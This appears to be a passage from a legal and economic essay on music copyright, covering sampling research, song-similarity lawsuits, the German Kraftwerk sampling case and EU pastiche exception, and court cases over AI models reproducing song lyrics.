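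Didwania then checked the result with placebo tests, rerunning the analysis with each expiry date moved forward or backward by two, five and ten years. If song A had been coming back into fashion during the 1970s, a false expiry date of 1975 would also have seemed to increase its use. In the working paper, she reported that none of the false dates produced a significant effect, so the change appears to have come when the real copyright ended.

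This is better evidence of cause than the comparisons of hip-hop before and after *Grand Upright*, because songs lost protection at different times and the law set the dates. Its main weakness is that one song's loss of protection can affect how often others are used. A bandleader who needs an old tune may choose song A over song B because A has lost protection. That adds a use to A and removes one from B, which widens the gap between them without changing the total number of new recordings. Some of the effect Didwania found could come from such switching.

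The songs in her study also differ from the funk records that hip-hop producers wanted. The expired copyrights covered compositions, so the findings apply most directly to people who play an old tune again, and less to those who copy a recording. Expiry also removes the fee, the owner's veto and the work of finding the owner all at once, so the study cannot show which of them had limited reuse. A law that kept the fee but abolished the veto, like the one for cover versions, might recover only part of the lost reuse.

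### Copies that can replace the song

A sample rarely competes with its source. Someone who wants to hear Funkadelic's "Get Off Your Ass and Jam" will not be satisfied by two seconds of its guitar in an N.W.A track. The studies of sampling measure this kind of reuse, and source songs gained less when the new song was in the same genre. Watson's data come closer to measuring competition because they include covers, which a listener can play instead of the original, but his published average does not separate covers from samples.

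Films reuse recordings without altering them. *Let that Sync in* (Aguiar and Chen, 2024) combined data from Netflix with data from Shazam, an app that identifies a song from its sound. People were substantially more likely to look up a song on Shazam when it appeared in a film with more Netflix exposure, and this held after controls for the song's quality. Reuse in films also raised songs' consumption on the Spotify charts. The filmmakers had licensed the music, and viewers heard it as part of a story, so this too is evidence about paid reuse in a new work.

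Online videos provide evidence on how access to a full song affects record sales. In 2009, nearly all music videos on YouTube were blocked in Germany because of a legal dispute, and in 2013 the video service VEVO opened there with a large catalogue. In *Video Killed the Radio Star?*, Peukert and Kretschmer estimated that access to videos raised record sales by about 5% to 10%, so even a full copy can promote a song. But Hiller's earlier study of Warner's removal of its music from YouTube found that videos displaced sales of popular albums.

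The dispute between Universal Music and TikTok is a more recent test. Universal withdrew its music from the app from February to May 2024, complaining that short clips of the catchiest parts replaced paid listening. *The Value of Silence* compares Universal's songs on Spotify and YouTube with those of Sony and Warner, which stayed on TikTok, in a set of 235,741 tracks. Universal's total streams did not change significantly. Songs that had been on TikTok gained 2% to 3% after the withdrawal, so the clips had been substituting for streams. Songs that had never been there lost 1% to 3%, mostly because fewer people were discovering their artists through other tracks on TikTok.

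These small percentages amount to large sums. *The Value of Silence* estimates that Universal would have gained about $317 million a year from Spotify alone by staying off TikTok, compared with the roughly $111 million that TikTok had been paying. The estimate assumes that removing songs from TikTok increases their streams, but Bairathi and colleagues, using about 60,000 tracks from the same dispute, found that removal reduced streams. *The Value of Silence* cites TikTok's later agreement to pay more as support for its result, but TikTok may have agreed only because it needed the music back.

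Therefore, only the TikTok and YouTube studies bear on AI outputs that repeat a song closely enough to replace it, and their results conflict on whether such copies help or hurt the original. Interested listeners could find the original because TikTok gave each track a music page and music videos normally name the song and performer. A copy that does not identify its source could have a worse effect, but none of these studies measured that. They also did not measure the effect of printed lyrics, which a reader can use in full without playing the song.

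## "Blurred Lines" and lawsuits decided by substantial similarity

Courts that disagree about samples all use the substantial similarity test when a songwriter is accused of copying a composition but not a recording. The test sets no fixed limit on how much a songwriter can copy, so lawsuits between songwriters are good evidence of how a flexible standard burdens musicians.

### A verdict without a sample

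The lawsuit that alarmed songwriters most was *Williams v. Gaye*, which the Ninth Circuit decided in 2018. Robin Thicke and Pharrell Williams wrote "Blurred Lines" in 2012, and it became the world's best-selling single of 2013. Marvin Gaye's family thought it copied his 1977 hit "Got To Give It Up". Both men acknowledged that Gaye had inspired them, but nobody accused them of sampling him. An older copyright act governed Gaye's song, so the trial judge limited the family's rights to the six pages of sheet music filed with the Copyright Office, and the jury never heard the hit record. Gaye could not read music fluently, and an unidentified transcriber had written the pages.

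The Ninth Circuit uses two tests. Experts first break both songs into elements and compare them objectively. Jurors then judge whether an ordinary person would find the "total concept and feel" of the songs substantially similar. A combination of elements can count even if nobody owns any of them separately. The Gaye family's musicologist, Judith Finell, described a "constellation" of eight similarities, including a vocal phrase, the hooks, the bass melodies and the percussion. The defence's musicologist, Sandy Wilbur, disputed all eight. In March 2015 the jury found infringement and awarded about $7.4 million. The judge reduced this to about $5.3 million but gave the family half of the song's future songwriting and publishing income.

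Two of the three appeal judges upheld the verdict against Thicke and Williams without deciding for themselves whether the songs were too similar. The defence had not asked for judgment as a matter of law before the jury began deliberating, so the judges would have ordered a new trial only if no evidence at all supported the verdict. They described their decision as a cautionary tale for trial lawyers.

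Judge Jacqueline Nguyen dissented, warning that the majority had let the family "copyright a musical style" and had struck a devastating blow to future musicians. She went through Finell's list note by note. The main vocal phrase has ten notes in Gaye's song and twelve in "Blurred Lines", and no note in one has the same pitch, rhythm and placement as a note in the other. A four-note theme in Gaye's sheet music has the same pitches and rhythm as part of "Happy Birthday to You", but shares no pitches with its supposed counterpart in "Blurred Lines". The two songs have no chords in common. Nguyen also calculated that only 1,728 three-note sequences are possible, while the Copyright Office registered more than 40,000 sound recordings in 2016 alone.

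Judge Nguyen's musical analysis in dissent is persuasive, and the majority replied mostly on procedural grounds. But her warning about future musicians was a prediction, which later evidence can test.

The ruling gave songwriters little guidance because the judges deferred to the jury and did not explain which similarities amounted to infringement. In IPWatchdog's *Ninth Circuit says 'Blurred Lines' Infringed* (2018), the lawyer Michael Keyes noted the majority's statement that "no one magical combination of factors" proves infringement, and thought this remark left future claimants plenty of room.

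### Three claims over common material

Defendants won the next three famous cases. In 2014, the trust that owned "Taurus", an instrumental by the band Spirit, sued Led Zeppelin over the opening notes of "Stairway to Heaven" (1971). According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *R.I.P. Inverse Ratio Rule* (2020), the jury found that Led Zeppelin had access to "Taurus" but that the songs were not substantially similar. Three appeal judges ordered a new trial, but in 2020 a larger panel of the Ninth Circuit reinstated the verdict.

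The larger panel also abolished the inverse ratio rule, which let an owner with strong evidence of access win by showing less similarity. The judges wrote that the rule "defies logic, and creates uncertainty for the courts and the parties", as quoted in IPWatchdog's *Ninth Circuit Alters Its Approach to Assessing Copyright Infringement* (2020). The rule would have made it harder for defendants to win over time, since streaming gives almost everyone access to almost every song. The panel also approved an instruction that copyright does not protect common elements such as arpeggios, descending chromatic scales and three-note sequences, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Skidmore v. Led Zeppelin* (2020).

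Katy Perry's case concerned a short repeating instrumental figure in "Dark Horse" (2013). The rapper Flame and two co-writers said it came from their 2008 song "Joyful Noise", and a jury awarded them $2.8 million. The trial judge threw out the award, and in *Gray v. Hudson* (2022) the Ninth Circuit agreed with her that both figures consisted entirely of commonplace elements and that Flame and his co-writers had not combined them in an original way. Judge Milan Smith wrote the opinion, as he had the majority opinion on "Blurred Lines", where procedural limits had kept him from assessing the music.

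Structured Asset Sales, which buys royalty rights and sells securities based on them, owned a ninth of the royalties from Gaye's "Let's Get It On" (1973). It sued Ed Sheeran, claiming that his "Thinking Out Loud" (2014) copied the song's four-chord progression and the syncopated rhythm of its chord changes. The judge at the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (2023) at first refused to end the case, because courts in that circuit usually leave the originality of such a combination to a jury. In May 2023 a jury in a separate lawsuit over the same two songs cleared Sheeran, and twelve days later the judge reversed his decision and ended the case. The Second Circuit agreed in November 2024. According to Justia's summary, it reasoned that strong protection for simple combinations of common elements could thwart creativity.

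Under these rulings, a songwriter in New York or California can use a stock chord progression, a scale or a plain repeated figure with little risk. But no court has said how many common elements make an original combination, so a songwriter who uses a slightly less common mixture still has to guess at the risk. Perry also waited about nine years after releasing her song for the appeal ruling, and Sheeran waited ten.

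### Who gets sued

The legal scholars Bell and Parchomovsky have argued that a vague standard makes people too careful, because they risk liability only if they are not careful enough. Haley replied in *Copyright Disincentives* (2026) that musicians must know about the verdicts and expect to be sued themselves for this to happen. He pointed to file-sharing, which record companies failed to stop even after a jury awarded $1.92 million against one woman for sharing 24 songs.

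Haley and his assistants searched federal court records for copyright cases involving at least one party that Bloomberg's database classes as part of the music industry. They read each complaint and kept those alleging that one composition copied another, excluding disputes that were only about a sample. That left 156 suits filed from 2016 to 2025, between 13 and 19 a year. All but six named at least one of the three major record companies as a defendant. In 126 of the suits, the accused song had reached Billboard's Hot 100, and 37 of those songs had reached number one. Haley found no case in which a major company sued a smaller musician over a composition alone.

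Legal costs help explain why. Haley cites a 2013 estimate that a copyright claim worth less than $1 million costs an average of $303,000 to litigate through discovery, when the parties exchange evidence, and $521,000 through trial. A company that sued an unknown songwriter over one song could win at most $150,000 in statutory damages, which the songwriter probably couldn't pay.

Haley's figures for how the suits ended are as follows.

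| Outcome by February 2026 | Suits |
|---|---|
| Defendant won before trial | 47 |
| Defendant won at trial | 1 |
| Court dismissed the suit on its own initiative | 20 |
| Parties settled | 45 |
| Plaintiff withdrew, with no evidence of a settlement | 22 |
| Still pending | 18 |
| Outcome not given | 3 |

He reports no win for a plaintiff. The one trial was Sheeran's, since the suits against Thicke, Led Zeppelin and Perry began before 2016.

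The settlements deserve more weight than Haley gives them. People without lawyers brought 39 of the suits and settled only two, while more than a third of the others settled (43 of nearly 120). The terms are private, but defendants presumably paid something in many of these cases, even though courts hardly ever ruled for the plaintiffs.

Haley also interviewed six musicians between October 2024 and January 2025. All knew about "Blurred Lines", and none had changed how they worked. One joked about a possible lawsuit, saying, "I would be thrilled if they thought it were worth their while." A retired professor who composes concert music sometimes worried about resemblances, but only for a day or two. Another musician would hold back a song that accidentally repeated a familiar melody, because it would not feel like their own work.

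The court records are stronger evidence than the interviews. Haley's Bloomberg filter probably missed suits between individuals, which inflates the share of suits against major companies. He checked one month without the filter and found only one suitable case it had missed, and that case also named Sony. The filter should not have missed a major company suing a small musician, because the company would have matched it. The absence of such suits is therefore his most reliable finding, but court records do not include threatening letters or private deals.

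The interviewees were independent, jazz and classical musicians, while nearly all the lawsuits are against writers of chart hits. Their answers suggest that fear of being sued has not spread far beyond the charts, though six people are too few to establish this. Haley also left out sampling, so his results do not contradict the evidence that clearance changed hip-hop.

### Credits for songs that may not infringe

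Hit songwriters do sometimes pay to avoid lawsuits. The Killers' "Run for Cover" (2017) contains the words "redemption song", the title of a Bob Marley classic, and the band agreed to list Marley, who died in 1981, as a co-author. Lemley and Holmes (2025), in *Authoring While Dead*, describe a growing practice of settling even weak claims this way, and also cite Olivia Rodrigo's credit to the band Paramore. (Holmes appears to be a joke in the same spirit: Oliver W. Holmes Jr. was a Supreme Court justice who died in 1935.)

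According to Haley, Lemley documented 38 such credits. In 16 cases the new song's writers added the credit before release, and in another 11 they probably did. Someone must have noticed those resemblances before any lawsuit, which is the best available, if indirect, evidence that labels check new songs. Labels can hire musicologists to do this, but reliable figures on how many do are hard to find. Jones Day's *Blurred Lines Between Inspiration and Infringement* (2018) suggested that artists take extra care when drawing on earlier songs, but offered no evidence that they were doing so.

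Sam Smith's "Stay with Me" shows how much a songwriting credit can cost. Its chorus resembles Tom Petty's "I Won't Back Down", which Smith denied having heard. Petty thought the similarity was probably an accident. Smith's side still gave Petty and his co-writer Jeff Lynne 12.5% of the royalties to avoid a lawsuit, according to the legal article *Have I Heard That Before?*

*Do You Get Deja Vu?*, an article on retroactive credits, argues that decisions like Rodrigo's press other artists to give credits whether or not they agree that the songs are similar. Cautious labels made sample clearance a custom in the same way. Lemley thinks many claimants mainly want recognition, and proposes an "inspiration credit" that carries no ownership. David Fagundes, reviewing the article for Jotwell in 2026, suspected that many also want money. Haley found no sign that the practice had spread to smaller artists,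 but his court records and six interviews were unlikely to reveal it.

### Paying before release or after a hit

A label that follows the clearance practice pays for every sample before release, even on records that flop, and knows the upfront cost once the owners have quoted their terms. Most songwriters accused of copying a composition have already had a hit, so they can afford to pay more than an unknown producer. But they cannot budget for a claim they do not expect, or ask permission for a resemblance they have not noticed.

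On average, the substantial similarity standard looks cheaper than clearance. There were about 16 suits a year and 40,000 recordings registered in 2016, or one suit for every 2,500 recordings. If each suit cost $521,000 to defend, the average would be about $200 a recording, compared with $1,700 in agency fees alone for clearing one sample. The $200 is a rough figure that excludes damages, settlements and credits, but even five times that amount would be less than the agency fees.

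Costs vary widely around the average. Most songwriters pay nothing, Smith's side gave up an eighth of the royalties, and Thicke faced a bill of up to $4.6 million. Haley points out that Thicke had earned almost $5.7 million from "Blurred Lines" by the time of the trial, so he would still have kept about $1 million. That excludes his own lawyers' fees. His record companies paid no damages, because the jury cleared them and the appeal judges restored that part of the verdict.

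A bright-line rule is possible for compositions too. Joseph Fishman, a law professor, proposed in 2018 that copyright in music should protect only the melody, so that a songwriter who doesn't copy the melody doesn't infringe. Under his rule the Gaye family could not have relied on percussion or keyboard parts, though the parties could still have argued over the vocal phrases. Haley objects that the rule favours European ideas of what matters in music and disadvantages genres that Black musicians pioneered. Three other scholars had welcomed the "Blurred Lines" verdict partly because the old focus on melody had disadvantaged artists of colour.

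Haley would keep the standard but reduce the reward for suing. Someone who had bought a copyright and sued over an unintended resemblance could recover only the lower of actual and statutory damages, and so never more than $150,000. Gaye's family could still have won millions, but a firm like Structured Asset Sales would have little reason to spend $521,000 on a trial.

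## Pelham v. Hütter: from a recognisability rule to a pastiche test

In 1977 the German electronic band Kraftwerk released "Metall auf Metall". Twenty years later the producer Moses Pelham and a co-writer copied about two seconds of its rhythm without permission, slowed it down and looped it continuously under "Nur mir", a hip-hop song by Sabrina Setlur. The band's founders, Ralf Hütter and Florian Schneider, started a legal fight in 1999 that lasted until September 2026 (Klassen-Rock, 2026, *Metall auf Metall*). The law changed during that time, and Kraftwerk won when judges applied a bright-line rule to the two seconds but lost when they later applied a flexible standard.

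Their main claim relied on the right European law gives to producers of recordings, which resembles the US copyright in sound recordings. According to IPPT's *CJEU* (2026), a case summary, their fallback claims relied on performers' rights, the copyright in the composition and unfair competition law.

### Could the producer have made the sound himself?

The Hamburg courts sided with Kraftwerk in 2004 and 2006. In 2008 the Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof), Germany's highest civil court, held that copying even the smallest part of a recording infringes the producer's right, much as the Sixth Circuit had held in *Bridgeport*. But German law also had a "free use" provision, which let an artist base an independent new work on an older one without permission. The court extended this provision to recordings, except where the sampler could have made the sound himself and so had no need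 to copy it.

The case went back to Hamburg, where the court had to decide how hard it would have been in 1997 to imitate two seconds of metallic percussion. It ruled against Pelham again in 2011, and the Federal Court of Justice upheld that decision in December 2012. The Federal Court judged the difficulty by what a producer of average skill with ordinary equipment could have done, rather than by what Pelham himself could have done.

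This test gave the strongest protection to the sounds that were easiest to reproduce. A producer might have been free to copy a singer's inimitable scream but not a plain drum hit. The test also made lawsuits depend on expert evidence about old studio equipment, and as equipment improved, fewer sounds would have remained free to copy. Like Judge Guy in *Bridgeport*, the German judges assumed that a replayed sound was a good substitute for the original.

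The Federal Constitutional Court rejected that assumption in 2016. Bundesgerichtshof (2023), a later order in the same case, records that the constitutional judges quashed the 2008 and 2012 judgments along with the second Hamburg one. They held that the lower courts had given too little weight to artistic freedom, which the German constitution protects. In their view, sampling is part of how hip-hop sounds, so replaying a part is not an equal substitute. They also did not accept that a licence solves the problem, because an owner may refuse or name any price, and the difficulty grows with each sample in a track. They weighed these concerns against the harm to Kraftwerk, which they thought slight because hardly anyone would buy "Nur mir" instead of "Metall auf Metall". They added that lawmakers could allow sampling and still require payment, for example a fee that depends on the new song's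 commercial success.

The American evidence on clearance costs and on sales of sampled songs supports much of this reasoning.

### The EU Court's rule of 2019

European law governs the producer's right, so the Federal Court of Justice referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union in 2017. On 29 July 2019 the EU Court ruled that a producer can prohibit the use of even a very short sample, unless the new recording contains it "in a modified form unrecognisable to the ear". It also held that a record containing a few samples is not a "copy" of the older record, because it does not reproduce all or a substantial part of it. Finally, it ruled out Germany's free-use provision, because member states may not add to the exceptions listed in EU law.

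ByteFM (2019), a German radio station, called the decision forward-looking because it let musicians use recordings without permission if they altered them enough. The decision did allow this, but it did not help Pelham, because listeners could still recognise the rhythm. In Kaplow's terms, the decision was a fairly simple rule. A producer could play a track to a few people before release and get a good idea of whether it needed permission, whereas the old German test required an opinion on what other producers could have done.

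For samples too slight to recognise, the 2019 rule gives roughly the same result as the Ninth Circuit's test. If the sample is recognisable, an American producer can still argue fair use, while a European one has to find a specific exception. Quotation is one, but according to the Wolters Kluwer blog post *All you need is dialogue*, the EU Court required the person quoting to intend to enter into a dialogue with the quoted work.

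Germany repealed its free-use provision and, from 7 June 2021, allowed the use of published works for caricature, parody and pastiche. In April 2022 the Hamburg appeal court therefore had to judge the loop separately for three periods:

| When someone copied or sold "Nur mir" | Law that applied | Was the loop lawful? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 December 2002, the deadline for adopting the EU copyright directive | German free use | Yes |
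| 22 December 2002 to 6 June 2021 | EU recognisability rule | No |
| From 7 June 2021 | German pastiche exception | Yes |

Kraftwerk appealed on the last period, and in 2023 the Federal Court of Justice asked the EU Court what "pastiche" means.

### What counts as pastiche

The German judges asked whether pastiche is a catch-all for any artistic engagement with an older work, and whether the artist must have intended a pastiche. In an advisory opinion, Advocate General Nicholas Emiliou proposed defining it fairly narrowly, as an open imitation of an older work's "aesthetic language" that listeners are meant to recognise as an imitation. "Nur mir" might not have met this definition, because the Hamburg judges had found that the song neither imitated Kraftwerk's style nor made fun of it.

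The Grand Chamber of the EU Court, which hears its most important cases, chose a wider definition on 14 April 2026. According to the CJEU's *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the exception for 'pastiche'* (2026), a press release, a work qualifies if it

- evokes one or more existing works
- differs noticeably from them
- uses some of their characteristic protected elements to engage in an artistic or creative dialogue that is recognisable as such

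The dialogue may be an open imitation of style, a tribute, or a humorous or critical response. Hidden imitation and plagiarism do not qualify, and the exception does not cover every creative use of protected material. It is enough that someone who knows the original would recognise the pastiche, so nobody has to prove what the artist intended.

The last point mattered in practice because the Hamburg court had made no findings about intention. A different answer would probably have led to another hearing about what two songwriters intended in 1997.

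Copyright scholar Eleonora Rosati's IPKat commentary, *CJEU delivers pastiche-style judgment on … pastiche*, suggests that the Court has created a new fictional person, similar to the average consumer in trademark law, who knows the older work and has the understanding needed to recognise the pastiche. Judges will have to decide how much this person knows, and a devoted Kraftwerk fan will hear far more allusions than a casual one.

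### A looped beat, a buried sample and a tribute

If a producer loops two seconds of drums from a 1970s funk record under a new rap, anyone who knows the record will hear it, and the rap makes the track noticeably different. It is harder to show that the track is in artistic dialogue with the record. The Hamburg judges found such engagement in "Nur mir" because the song moved the rhythm to a different genre, slowed it down and altered its metre, while still audibly alluding to the original. The Federal Court of Justice later relied on those findings, so a change of genre with some reworking can be enough.

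De Vroey and Verbaenen (2026), in *Pelham II*, asked whether simply placing a recognisable fragment in a new context would also qualify as pastiche, and feared a "free ticket to commercial exploitation" if it did. "Nur mir" does not settle this, because Pelham changed the tempo and metre as well as the setting. A producer who puts an unaltered funk loop in a similar-sounding track has a weaker case for pastiche, and plenty of early 1990s hip-hop was made from such loops.

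A buried sample, such as the horn hit in Madonna's "Vogue" with its raised pitch and added effects, is easier to judge. If listeners cannot recognise it, it does not infringe under the 2019 rule, and the producer needs no exception. It could not be a pastiche anyway, because nobody would hear a dialogue with the original recording. The Federal Court of Justice judges recognisability by the ear of an average music listener, not an expert who has been told what to listen for.

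If a producer tries to hide a sample but listeners still recognise it, the sample infringes, and the attempt to hide it makes it look like the concealed imitation that the EU Court excluded from pastiche. A European producer is therefore safest with a sample that listeners either cannot recognise or will recognise easily.

An open tribute has the clearest claim to the pastiche exception, because the EU Court named tribute as a form of dialogue. A send-up is also a form of dialogue, so a European court could go straight to whether a track like Biz Markie's "Alone Again" was different enough from the original, while an American court might have to decide whether it was a send-up or a tribute.

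Calling a record a tribute does not make it one, though, and a faithful remake of a whole song would probably not be noticeably different from the original. Exceptions in EU copyright law must also pass the three-step test, which bars uses that conflict with the normal exploitation of the original or unreasonably harm its owner's interests. Rosati notes that the Grand Chamber did not explicitly address this test, but Fiedler (2026), in *Zwei Sekunden Kraftwerk, 27 Jahre Rechtsstreit*, counts it among the limits that still apply to samplers. A tribute that people play instead of the original would have trouble passing the test.

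### Victory or narrow exception

Schalast (2026), a law firm that celebrated Pelham's success, described the April judgment as a step towards "a complete vindication of artistic freedom". Heuking (2026), another firm, thought the Court had significantly lowered the threshold for pastiche, although national courts would still have to draw the line in each case. Baud, in *Music Sampling and Pastiche*, described a middle course between a very narrow exception and a catch-all.

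Wolters Kluwer's post is more cautious, noting that the Court did not presume samples to be pastiche and that nobody yet knows how much dialogue a judge will require. It also criticises the definition because, if humorous engagement counts as pastiche, every parody is also a pastiche and the separate parody exception seems redundant.

The cautious reading is the better guide for a working musician, mainly because distributors usually require artists to promise that they hold the necessary rights, so a good legal argument may not get a track onto a streaming service. The post still expects the ruling to help some artists bargain. For example, if an owner could expect €10,000 from a clear infringement, a 40% chance that a court would accept a pastiche defence cuts the expected sum to €6,000, which gives the owner reason to settle for less. But a weak defence is riskier in Germany than in the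 US, because the losing side there normally pays both sides' legal costs.

Neither reading is based on data about what European musicians do. Wolters Kluwer's post predicts that licensing will stay much as it was but gives no figures, and the song counts by McLeish and Saúde cover American charts from before 1994. Germany introduced its pastiche exception in June 2021, while French law has long had one, so a researcher could count recognisable samples on German and French releases before and after that date. The comparison would miss any effect that came later, when the EU Court explained what "pastiche" means, and any distributors that apply one clearance policy across Europe would make the difference between the countries smaller.

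### How German courts have applied the test

On 3 September 2026 the Federal Court of Justice rejected Kraftwerk's appeal. Clarke-Williams (2026), in *Kraftwerk sample acceptable as pastiche, German court rules*, reported the outcome, and Beckmann (2026), in *Volltext BGH liegt vor*, reproduces the court's headnotes. In them, the court adopts the EU Court's definition almost word for word, including the point about intention. It also holds that if copyright law allows a use, the owner normally cannot attack it as unfair imitation under competition law. Without the second holding, an artist could have won on pastiche and then lost on Kraftwerk's last alternative claim.

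The copying still counts as a reproduction that interferes with the owners' rights, as Fiedler explains, but the pastiche exception excuses it. The judgment covers only the period since June 2021. In April, Schalast was still waiting for the Federal Constitutional Court to rule on the middle period, when the recognisability rule applied and the same loop was unlawful.

Within weeks, the next case had the opposite outcome. A songwriter had written lyrics about her own life, and her partner produced the music with Suno, an AI music generator. About three months after the song came out, another artist released two versions of a song containing substantial parts of the lyrics (Pfitzer, 2026, *Songtext geschützt trotz KI*). In early October, the appeal court in Frankfurt upheld an order against the copying. According to Schlinger (2026), in *OLG Frankfurt setzt sich in Urteil mit Pastiche-Schranke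 auseinander*, the judges rejected the pastiche defence because the later song obviously lacked any artistic dialogue with the earlier one.

The songwriter's lawyer, Götz Schneider-Rothhaar, calls this the first final decision to apply the pastiche conditions since the Kraftwerk ruling. The decision suggests that the dialogue requirement has some force, and that taking someone's words for a new song is not enough. But both cases were fairly easy on their facts. Pelham had moved a short piece of percussion into another genre, while the Frankfurt defendants had used large parts of a personal text for much the same purpose as its author. The samples that worry De Vroey and Verbaenen fall between these cases.

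### Pastiche and AI imitations

People often use music generators to imitate, and the EU Court gives "an overt stylistic imitation" as an example of dialogue, but this does not make AI imitations lawful in Europe in general. As Rosati's commentary shows, the Court did not specifically address imitating a style, and it noted that the pastiche exception concerns only protected elements. A track that has Kraftwerk's cold, mechanical manner but none of its protected material needs no exception.

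Emiliou also thought that someone who closely imitates the style of a single work may take original elements from it, especially when they appear in combination. This resembles the theory on which Marvin Gaye's family won the "Blurred Lines" case, and it could apply to a prompt that asks for something just like one named song. The Grand Chamber left the point open.

The pastiche test distinguishes fairly well between outputs that take protected material. A memorised output, such as the song lyrics ChatGPT repeated in the Munich case, does not differ noticeably from its source. An output that changes a few notes or words to avoid detection is a concealed imitation. The best candidate for pastiche is an output that openly refers to a known work and changes it a lot, such as a new piece that includes a few bars of a disco hit arranged for string quartet. Listeners who know the hit would hear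 the reference, as they did in "Nur mir".

Heuking stresses that the Court looks at the effect of the new work and leaves motives aside. A test based on intention would have been hard to apply to AI, because a model has no artistic purpose and a user's prompt may be only a few words long. But the exception covers "creations", and the Court did not have to decide whether a track counts as one if software made nearly all of it. The Frankfurt decision does not answer that question either. Schneider-Rothhaar welcomed it for confirming that human work inside an AI-assisted song keeps its protection, but the case concerned someone who copied from such a song, not a generator that copied from an older one.

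AI companies may also find the pastiche defence awkward to use. When GEMA sued Suno over outputs resembling well-known songs, Suno argued that the originals were not recognisable in them, and the court's summary of its defence lists no pastiche argument (LG München I, 2026). A company can plead both arguments in the alternative, but listeners who do not recognise the original in an output cannot recognise a dialogue with it.

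## Court cases over lyrics, characters and other model outputs

Cases over song lyrics have produced the clearest court rulings so far on what AI models may output. Lyrics are short and appear on many websites, so the same words occur many times in a model's training data, and the model can often repeat them. A judge can then compare the output directly with the original.

### Nine German songs

GEMA's case against OpenAI relied on nine songs, including Helene Fischer's "Atemlos durch die Nacht" and Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer". The prompts were simple requests for the lyrics of a named song, its chorus or a particular verse. Web search was off, so the lyrics had to come from the model itself. ChatGPT returned much of them word for word, though some answers contained mistakes or invented lines.

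OpenAI argued that its models do not store particular songs, only parameters that reflect what they learned from the training data as a whole. It also argued that users should be responsible for outputs, since no output exists without a user's prompt.

The Munich judges rejected both arguments. They found that the matching passages were too long and complex to be a coincidence, so the models had to contain the lyrics in some form, and storing them as probabilities made no difference. They held OpenAI responsible for the outputs because it had chosen the training data, built the models and run them. A user who asks for the words to "Männer" supplies none of the protected text, but the case against OpenAI would be weaker if the user pasted in half a song and asked for the rest.

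For the outputs, the judges asked whether the original elements of the lyrics were still recognisable, and found that they were despite the chatbot's mistakes. This test is close to a bright-line rule, much like the EU Court's 2019 rule on samples. A recognisable copy infringes unless it fits a listed exception. The judges did not need to find that any songwriter had lost money. GEMA lost only its claim that ChatGPT had harmed the songwriters' personal rights by attributing garbled lyrics to them.

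Under this ruling, software that blocked every lyric before it reached a user would solve only part of OpenAI's problem, because the copy that the court found inside the model would remain. OpenAI has appealed.

### Is the model itself a copy?

The Munich court took the same view of memorisation in July 2026, when GEMA won against the music generator Suno. According to *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026), in the journalists' union magazine The Freelance, the judges compared a model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which also discards some detail and still counts as a copy. The High Court in London had decided otherwise in November 2025, in the picture agency Getty Images' case against the image-generator company Stability AI. It held that Stability's model was not an infringing copy because it did not store the photographs.

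Getty had also complained about the model's outputs, but it dropped that claim during the trial after Stability blocked the prompts in question. The judge therefore did not decide which test applied to the outputs.

US law has not settled whether a model is a copy. In *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) predict that under current law, courts will most likely find that a model contains a work only if the work is easy to extract. They call this outcome unsatisfying as policy. Lemley has represented AI companies in some of the cases the paper discusses, though he had no clients by July 2026.

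Their test does not specify how many attempts a judge should allow. Suppose a model repeats a verse once in every 1,000 requests for it. One user would probably give up before seeing it, but ten million requests would produce about 10,000 copies. A judge could reasonably find that the verse is hard to extract and still face thousands of infringing outputs.

### Claude and the guardrails

In 2023, the music publishers Universal, Concord and ABKCO sued Anthropic over its chatbot Claude. The News International's *Anthropic faces its next fair use test over song lyrics* (2026) describes a dispute over hundreds of songs by artists including Beyoncé and the Rolling Stones. According to the publishers' complaint, Claude gave nearly all the lyrics to Katy Perry's "Roar" when asked for them, and returned much of Don McLean's "American Pie" when asked to write a song about the death of Buddy Holly.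 Someone who made the second request had not asked for an existing song and might have published the result in good faith.

The publishers asked for an early court order covering both training and outputs. The parties settled the part about outputs with an agreement that Judge Eumi Lee approved in January 2025. Anthropic promised to keep its existing guardrails, the measures that stop Claude from reproducing lyrics, and to apply them to new models. It may change the guardrails as long as they don't become materially less effective. If the publishers think the guardrails are failing, they can notify Anthropic, which must investigate and either fix the problem or explain why it will not. Judge Lee can settle any disagreement. Anthropic admitted no wrongdoing. In March 2025, Judge Lee refused the early order on training.

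The agreement requires Anthropic to maintain a filter and respond to complaints, but it does not limit how many words Claude may quote. This suits a technology that changes every few months better than a fixed limit would. The agreement does not settle whether a given output infringes or who would be liable for it.

In March 2026, the publishers asked the judge to rule that Anthropic had infringed the lyrics to 499 songs, both in training and in outputs, and that neither use was fair, according to *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026), a page from PayAuthors, a site that tracks AI copyright cases. Anthropic replied in its own motion that training on the lyrics was fair use and that the person who prompts Claude is the direct infringer, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026). It added that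 the publishers' own agents had prompted many of the disputed outputs, and that it had strengthened its guardrails.

US law distinguishes direct infringement (making the copy) from secondary infringement (helping others copy, or profiting from copying that one could stop). Anthropic said that the publishers dropped their secondary claims the night before it filed its motion. If they did, and if the judge agrees that users make the copies, she could reject the claim over outputs without deciding whether the outputs were fair use.

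Anthropic's argument has some support in precedent. US courts usually hold a party directly liable for infringement only if its own deliberate act caused the copying. In a 2008 case about remote video recorders, a federal appeals court in New York held that the customer who pressed "record" made the copy, not the cable company. But that customer had chosen a particular programme, so the comparison is reasonable for someone who asks Claude for the words to "Roar" and poor for the Buddy Holly request, where the user did not know which song would come back.

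The point that the prompts came from the publishers' agents is weaker. In *Olan Mills v. Linn Photo* (1994), another appeals court held that a photo shop infringed when it copied portraits for the copyright owner's investigator, because the owner had hired him to test the shop and had not licensed the copies. The source of the prompts matters more to harm, since a copy that only an investigator has seen does not reduce the owner's sales.

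The publishers also used the outputs to attack Anthropic's defence of training. In August they argued that Claude's ability to return lyrics explained why Anthropic had copied them, according to PayAuthors' *Publishers answer that Anthropic's own claim it does not need their lyrics* (2026).

Judge Lee held two hearings in October 2026. At the first, she suggested that "mash-up" lyrics might be fair use and asked how to "slice and dice" the case (Law360, *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*). At the second, on 30 October, she called Anthropic's fair-use arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about the categories of output (Law360, *'I Can't Get An Answer'*).

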